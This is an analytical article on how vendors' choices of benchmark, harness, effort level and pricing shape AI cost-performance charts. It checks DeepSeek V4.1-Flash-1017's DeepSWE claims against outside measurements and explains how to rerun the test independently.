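A company that draws its own chart makes many choices, and each can move the points even if every number is accurate. The choice of benchmark probably matters most. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash-1017 scores 42.3%, while OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.6% for Claude Opus 5, 44.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If DeepSeek had used this benchmark, its model would still be on the frontier as long as it was the cheapest, but it would beat only Sol on both cost and score.

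Two tables can use the same benchmark name for different tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 28.6% on Agents' Last Exam in DeepSeek's table and 55.5% in OpenAI's. On Automation-Bench, it scores 50.3% in DeepSeek's table and 26.9% in OpenAI's. Gaps this large almost certainly come from different versions, subsets or scoring rules. DeepSeek's model, at 35.4% on Agents' Last Exam, ranks above Opus 5 in DeepSeek's table but would rank below it if compared with OpenAI's figure.

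The choice of harness can change both a model's score and its cost. In HAL's results, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% of the tasks for $4.72 with SWE-Agent. A second entry for the same model, presumably with HAL's general-purpose harness, solved 2% for $7.33. Developers also differ in which harness they report. LLM Reference notes that Moonshot used Claude Code for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 75.5% on DeepSWE, while Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses and reported the higher score. If the two harnesses are equally good and each score comes from four runs, reporting the higher one adds about 0.7 points on average through luck alone.

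The seller also chooses which effort settings to plot. OpenAI's table shows each model's best score at any effort level, which is reasonable for a table of scores. On a cost chart, that approach would often show rivals only at their most expensive settings and omit cheaper ones that score almost as well. A seller that plots its own model at five settings should do the same for its rivals.

A seller can also plot the combined result of several attempts as one point. Together AI calculated that DeepSeek's July model solved 70.1% of DeepSWE tasks at least once in two attempts, for about $0.20 in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 67.2% in one attempt for $0.61. On a chart, DeepSeek's two attempts would show a higher score at a lower cost than Luna's one, but the $0.20 doesn't include the cost of picking the working patch. With two attempts each, Luna led by 81.6% to 70.1%.

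Prices are the easiest part to change because nobody has to rerun the benchmark. One HAL page, *DeepSeek V3.1*, lists the model at 20% for $4.38 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. A later version, *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, lists the same score for $12.55. Between the two versions, HAL raised the input price in its calculation from $0.20 to $0.60 per million tokens and the output price from $0.80 to $1.70. The model counted as Pareto optimal at both costs, although the second was nearly three times the first.

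Testers also treat discounts differently. HAL leaves the discount for cached input out of its coding costs. Artificial Analysis includes it but uses DeepSeek's peak prices for V4.1-Flash-1017. Without the caching discount, the invented task would cost 34 times as much with Claude Opus 5 as with V4.1-Flash off-peak, instead of 57 times. DeepSeek's model is far cheaper either way, but this choice could easily change which of two models with similar costs looks cheaper.

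### What a curve adds to a score

Despite these weaknesses, a customer learns more from a cost-performance curve than from a score and a price list. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra costs about 22% less per task in the DeepSWE figures above. If both bills reflect these prices and a similar mix of input and output tokens, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol.

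The curve also shows how much each additional solved task costs. In HAL's results, Haiku solved 22 tasks for $65.31, or about $3 each, and Sonnet solved 36 for $463.90, or about $13 each. The 14 additional tasks cost $398.59, which is over $28 each. Whether to upgrade depends on whether a solved task is worth more than that. For V4.1-Flash-1017, a single score of 77% isn't enough to show whether maximum effort is worth paying for, but the same calculation between two effort settings would be.

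A published curve is also easier to refute than a general promise of lower costs, because a customer who runs the model at the stated effort and gets a much higher bill has evidence against it. To make this check possible, the company has to publish the data behind the curve. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For a cost curve, the audit trail must also include the token counts and prices behind each point.

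Datacurve publishes more of the data behind its cost-performance frontier than DeepSeek does. Its leaderboard data, which Epoch AI republishes, includes the average cost, output tokens and agent steps for every model at each effort level tested. Readers can use it to redraw the frontier with different rival models or without a setting they consider unfair. DeepSeek's curve is available only as an image, so readers can't update its points exactly when DeepSeek next changes its prices.

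## Checking the claims against outside measurements and a test of one's own

The 77% on DeepSWE still lacks independent confirmation. LLM Reference lists no result from Datacurve for V4.1-Flash-1017, and the leaderboard scores it lists are from 22 September, before the update. The Sage report's lower figure, 73.9%, comes from a competitor. But outsiders have measured the model's token use and cost on other tasks, and one company ran the September version on DeepSWE.

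### Fewer tokens at almost the same cost

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines ten tests, including tests of office work, command-line tasks, expert questions and reading long documents. V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45, the second highest among about 120 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives the figures for the September version. Both sets of results are for maximum effort, DeepSeek's peak prices and version 4.3.2 of the index, so the two versions can be compared fairly.

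| | September version | V4.1-Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 39 | 45 |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 253 million | 210 million |
| Output tokens per second | 209 | 230 |

The new version scored six points higher than the previous one with 17% fewer output tokens, which supports DeepSeek's claim that its outputs are shorter. It still used more output tokens than the median for comparable models, which is 140 million.

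The index version makes a small difference here. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists the September model at 40 on version 4.3, so comparing that score with the new model's 45 shows a gain of five points instead of six. The index may change again, because Artificial Analysis has marked two of the ten tests, SciCode and CritPt, as under review.

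The cost per task fell by only about a cent. The September version averaged 89,000 output tokens per task, which cost about $0.11 at peak prices, or 40% of the bill. Using 17% fewer output tokens saves less than two cents. A higher score at a slightly lower cost is still a Pareto improvement, at least at maximum effort, but a customer with this mix of work would hardly notice the saving.

凤凰网 reports that the average cost per DeepSWE task fell by about 60% from the previous version, a far larger saving than Artificial Analysis found. If that figure comes from DeepSeek's chart, the chart presumably uses the same prices for both versions, so the saving isn't an effect of comparing peak with off-peak prices, but it would still be DeepSeek's own measurement.

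DeepSeek's and Artificial Analysis's scores for the September version are reasonably close. DeepSeek reported 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Artificial Analysis measured 27% and 39%. DeepSeek's figure is higher on one test and lower on the other, so these results show no sign that DeepSeek inflates its scores.

### The September version on DeepSWE

The outside test closest to DeepSeek's comes from Fireworks, which sells access to open models, including this one. The forum post *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash任务成本远低于GPT-6 Astra，为什么团队收益还要另算？* (18924485322, 2026) reports the results Fireworks published on 14 September. V4.1-Flash scored 74.34% at $0.430 per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.12% at $6.524, about 15 times as much.

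These scores have enough decimal places to work out the number of passes. In four runs of 113 tasks, DeepSeek's 74.34% is 336 passes out of 452 and GPT-6 Astra's 74.12% is 335, so the models were one attempt apart. Astra's score matches the one on Datacurve's leaderboard at the same effort setting, so Fireworks probably copied it from there and ran only DeepSeek's model. Fireworks may have run that model just once, because 84 passes out of 113 is also 74.34%.

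V4.1-Flash ran at "max" effort and GPT-6 Astra at "xhigh" (extra high). Arena's rankings also include GPT-6 Astra at "max", so the comparison may not show the best performance or highest cost of OpenAI's model.

Fireworks' score for the September version is close to DeepSeek's own 74.2%. This is a good reason to take the 77% seriously, since DeepSeek probably tested both versions the same way. But Fireworks earns money when customers choose this model, and it tested the version that DeepSeek has since replaced.

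The bill is more informative than the score. About 99.6% of the input came from the cache, yet cached input made up 59.9% of the cost. At DeepSeek's peak prices, $0.43 would cover roughly 43 million tokens of cached input ($0.26), 170,000 of new input ($0.05) and 100,000 of output ($0.12). The invented task in the section on costs has similar amounts of new input and output but only 5 million cached tokens, so a real DeepSWE attempt at maximum effort apparently takes many more steps.

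This may explain how the October update could save so much more on DeepSWE than on the Intelligence Index. The cached part of the bill grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the new version took 40% fewer steps of the same size, that part would fall from $0.26 to $0.09 and the rest from $0.17 to $0.10, for a total of just under $0.20, less than half the original. Tests where the model answers a question in one go have no steps to cut. DeepSeek hasn't published step counts, so this is a guess, but anyone who repeats the benchmark can check it.

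The tie with GPT-6 Astra does not hold across Fireworks' other results. 18924485322 gives 86.5% for V4.1-Flash and 87.5% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 34.5% and 50.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis reports 39% for V4.1-Flash on the same exam, more than four points higher than Fireworks. The exam has 2,500 questions, so chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. The way a tester sets up and grades even a simple question-and-answer test can therefore change a score by more than DeepSeek's lead on DeepSWE.

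### Agent work with real users

The platform Arena ranks AI models by how well they do for its users. Its agent ranking is based on sessions in which people use agents for their own work, such as software engineering or financial analysis. The tasks are therefore realistic, and a developer can't train on them in advance as it could on a public benchmark. But models get different tasks, and users may approve work that a strict test would fail.

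Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists the models on its cost-performance frontier. These are the six with the highest scores:

| Model | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 (max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +3.74% | $0.12 |
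| GPT-6 Luna (max) | +2.86% | $0.08 |

Some cheaper models have negative net improvement scores, so the score isn't the share of tasks solved and is presumably relative to a typical model. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) adds that the new model ranked first among open models and eleventh overall, based on 7,498 sessions. It was also the best open model on confirmed task success, user feedback, the reliability of its shell commands and how well users could steer it. DoNews notes that an AI model wrote the article, but its 5.13% figure matches Arena's page. The median cost it gives, about $0.18, is a cent lower than Arena's, which is unsurprising because Arena calculates the median over the last 14 days.

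The claim to be the best open model is fragile. DeepSeek leads Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro by 1.4 points in net improvement, and the margin of error on that difference could be as much as ±1.6 points if net improvement behaved like a simple success rate and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had a similar number of sessions.

GPT-6.1 Sol is the most interesting rival in the table. It scores nearly nine points higher than DeepSeek's model and costs four times as much, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs 32 times as much. For a task where failure wastes ten minutes of someone's time, an extra $0.56 is easy to justify. Below $0.75, DeepSeek's model is in a strong position. If the frontier and the ranking cover the same models, all ten models that ranked above it cost at least that much, because any cheaper one would be on the frontier.

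Arena's $0.19 is similar to the estimate from DeepSeek's chart, but the two aren't directly comparable. Arena reports the median cost of whatever its users asked for, while DeepSeek reports the average cost of DeepSWE tasks. A few very long sessions would raise an average a lot but barely change a median.

Arena also ranks models on web development by having users choose the better of two models' results. According to 凤凰网, the new model had 1,670 points on 19 October, the most of any open model and 12 fewer than GPT-6 Sol. On the usual scale, a 12-point gap means that users would prefer GPT-6 Sol about 52% of the time. DeepSeek's model also ranked above Claude Opus 5, but it ran at maximum effort and Opus 5 only at "high". The result gives some support to DeepSeek's promise of whole projects from short requests, at least for websites.

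### Where the model stood by December 2026

Competitors released several stronger models within weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed V4.1-Flash-1017 on the Intelligence Index. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

The table lists these models' scores from LLM Reference, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), with DeepSeek's for comparison. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 hard professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. A dash means none of these sources has a score.

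| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Intelligence Index, October | GDPx, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 77.0% | 45 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 55 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | – | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 19.3% |

DeepSeek's model still has the highest DeepSWE score in the table, but each score comes from the model's own developer. Moonshot used Claude Code as its harness, and Anthropic averaged five trials in a harness it didn't name. On the Intelligence Index, however, DeepSeek's model is ten points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and thirteen behind Claude Opus 5.5. The best models' scores on DeepSWE are now too close together to distinguish the models well.

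Scores on the index from November onward aren't comparable with DeepSeek's 45, because Artificial Analysis (2026) was already using version 5 by 28 October.

LLM Reference doesn't list costs per DeepSWE task for the newer models, so we can't yet place them on DeepSeek's curve. Their list prices suggest that they would cost far more per task. Willison gives prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which are 13 and 17 times DeepSeek's off-peak prices, respectively. He says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the weights for download, so other hosts may charge less than Moonshot. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as V4.1-Flash, and needs much more hardware.

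A cheap model of similar ability would be a more serious threat. Two days after DeepSeek's release, MiniMax reported that its M3.1 Flash scored 73.7% on DeepSWE using mini-swe-agent. Whether M3.1 Flash belongs on the frontier depends on its cost per task, which LLM Reference doesn't give.

By late November, V4.1-Flash was still on the GDPx cost-performance frontier, but Kan and colleagues write that it "just barely sneaks in at the very low end". The other models on the frontier were all OpenAI's. V4.1-Flash's place there is weak evidence of its ability, since the cheapest model in a comparison is always on the frontier. GDPx also measures more than coding ability. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

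### Repeating the DeepSWE test

Anyone with an API account can test DeepSeek's claim. Datacurve publishes the tasks and the test program, Pier. Grading attempts by the rules of DeepSWE 1.1 requires a version of Pier newer than 0.3.0. Harbor, the program Pier was developed from, uses the same task format but blocks all internet traffic in these tasks, including the agent's requests to the model.

Before paying for a model, it helps to check the tests by running them on the reference solutions, as Kim did. If a solution fails on your machine, you can fix the cause or leave that task out for every model.

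Then settle the conditions, and write them down before the first run:

- **Model version.** DeepSeek may replace the model behind the API name `deepseek-flash` halfway through the test. A host or server that runs the 1017 weights avoids this.
- **Harness.** Use the same release of mini-swe-agent for every model. Pier can also run Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which is useful if your team works with one of them, but those results answer a different question.
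- **Effort.** Set DeepSeek's model to 100 to check the 77%, and run rivals at their highest setting too. A second, lower setting for each model is a good use of any money left over.
- **Prices.** Note when each attempt starts, so that you can tell peak from off-peak. Running all of DeepSeek's attempts off-peak is simpler, provided you will also use the model off-peak.

A trial on a few tasks will expose most faults in the setup. The options `--n-tasks 10 --sample-seed 0` select ten tasks at random, and using the same seed for the next model selects the same ten. Trying several seeds and reporting only the most favorable result would bias the comparison.

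The next table shows the cost and precision of larger tests. It is based on costs of $0.20 per attempt for DeepSeek's model and $6.52 for GPT-6 Astra, and on the earlier assumption that 60% of the variance comes from differences between tasks.

| Test | Attempts | V4.1-Flash-1017 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard error of a 77% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, one run | 10 | $2 | $65 | 13 points |
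| 28 tasks, four runs | 112 | $22 | $730 | 6.7 points |
| 113 tasks, one run | 113 | $23 | $737 | 4.0 points |
| 113 tasks, four runs | 452 | $90 | $2,950 | 3.3 points |

Running all 113 tasks once costs about the same as running 28 of them four times and gives a much more precise result, so on a limited budget it is better to add tasks before adding runs.

You need only the $90 run to check DeepSeek's 77%, because that claim involves no rival. Both runs would use the same 113 tasks, so the scores should differ only by run-to-run chance. If DeepSeek made eight attempts per task and you make four, your score should be within about three points of 77%. A score of 76% would be good confirmation, while 70% would suggest that DeepSeek's setup differed from yours in an important way or that its result was unusually lucky.

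### Counting the tokens and reading the failures

A test of your own should record the new input, cached input and output tokens for each attempt, along with the number of steps and whether it passed. The token counts let you work out what the same attempts would cost at another time of day or with another host.

The cost of an attempt can depend heavily on the host's price for cached input. The September version used an estimated 43 million cached tokens in one attempt, which cost $0.13 at DeepSeek's off-peak price but $1.29 at a host that charges ten times as much for cached input. Comparing the harness's total with the provider's invoice can also show whether the harness uses an old price list or overlooks caching.

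Together AI combines cost and score into one measure, the number of tasks solved per $100. In its DeepSWE test, DeepSeek's July model solved 532 tasks per $100 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 110. V4.1-Flash-1017 would solve 385 at $0.20 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra would solve about 11. The July model scores higher than V4.1-Flash-1017 partly because of lower prices that DeepSeek has since withdrawn, and it failed almost half of its attempts. Because a model that fails often can still score well if its attempts are cheap, the measure should always appear next to the pass rate.

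Failures are worth examining because their causes differ. For each attempt, Pier saves the fraction of tests passed, the failure messages and the full test output. These show whether the patch missed one detail or never worked. They may also reveal that the agent forgot to commit its changes, timed out or ran into a faulty test.

A fair test excludes only attempts that failed because of an outage or a similar technical fault, as the leaderboard does, and applies the same rule to all models. Rerunning attempts that "should have worked" only for the model you hope will win gives that model extra chances. DeepSeek outages are also worth reporting separately, since a customer would experience them too.

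It's also worth having your engineers read some of the successful patches, ideally without knowing which model wrote them, and timing their reviews, because no public benchmark can measure how long they take.

### Adding tasks from one's own code

DeepSWE's tasks have been public since May and come from open-source projects, so models may rank differently on a team's private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) shows how different the ranking can be, using ten tasks from private code licensed from companies. In one, the agent must correct a billing service so that each business charges the right tax, which involves exemptions, two versions of an outside tax service and several parts of the program.

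GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33.8% of these attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%, although the two are less than two points apart on DeepSWE. The comparison isn't clean, because each model ran in its developer's own harness. There were also only ten tasks, so even with eight runs of each, two or three unusual tasks could account for much of the gap. No DeepSeek model was tested. Still, it would be risky for a customer to assume from similar DeepSWE scores that the two OpenAI models are interchangeable, or that DeepSeek's model and a rival are.

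A team can put its own tasks in the format that Datacurve uses: an instruction, a file of settings, a description of the software environment, hidden tests and a reference solution. Pier can then run them the same way as the public ones. A good starting point is a change that the team has already made and is happy with. The team can restore the code to its state just before the change, remove the later history, and write the request as a colleague would have made it. The hidden tests should fail on the old code and pass with the team's solution. They should also accept other reasonable solutions, which is harder, and it helps to have them reviewed by someone who didn't write the original change.

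How the team picks the tasks can decide the result. If it tests V4.1-Flash-1017 only on problems its current model failed to solve, the new model will almost certainly look better, because the current model starts with a score of zero and some of its failures were bad luck. The team can avoid this bias by choosing tasks at random from the last few months of work and having both models attempt every task afresh.

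The prompts can also favor one model. Prompts that a team has spent a year adapting to Claude will suit Claude, but rewriting them for DeepSeek after seeing the first results gives DeepSeek the advantage. One solution is to adjust the prompts for each model on a few practice tasks, with the same time limit for each model, and leave those tasks out of the final count.

If company rules prevent the team from sending private code to DeepSeek, it can run the model on its own servers or use another host. If it uses another host, the team should test with that host's prices and caching, because they will determine what it pays.
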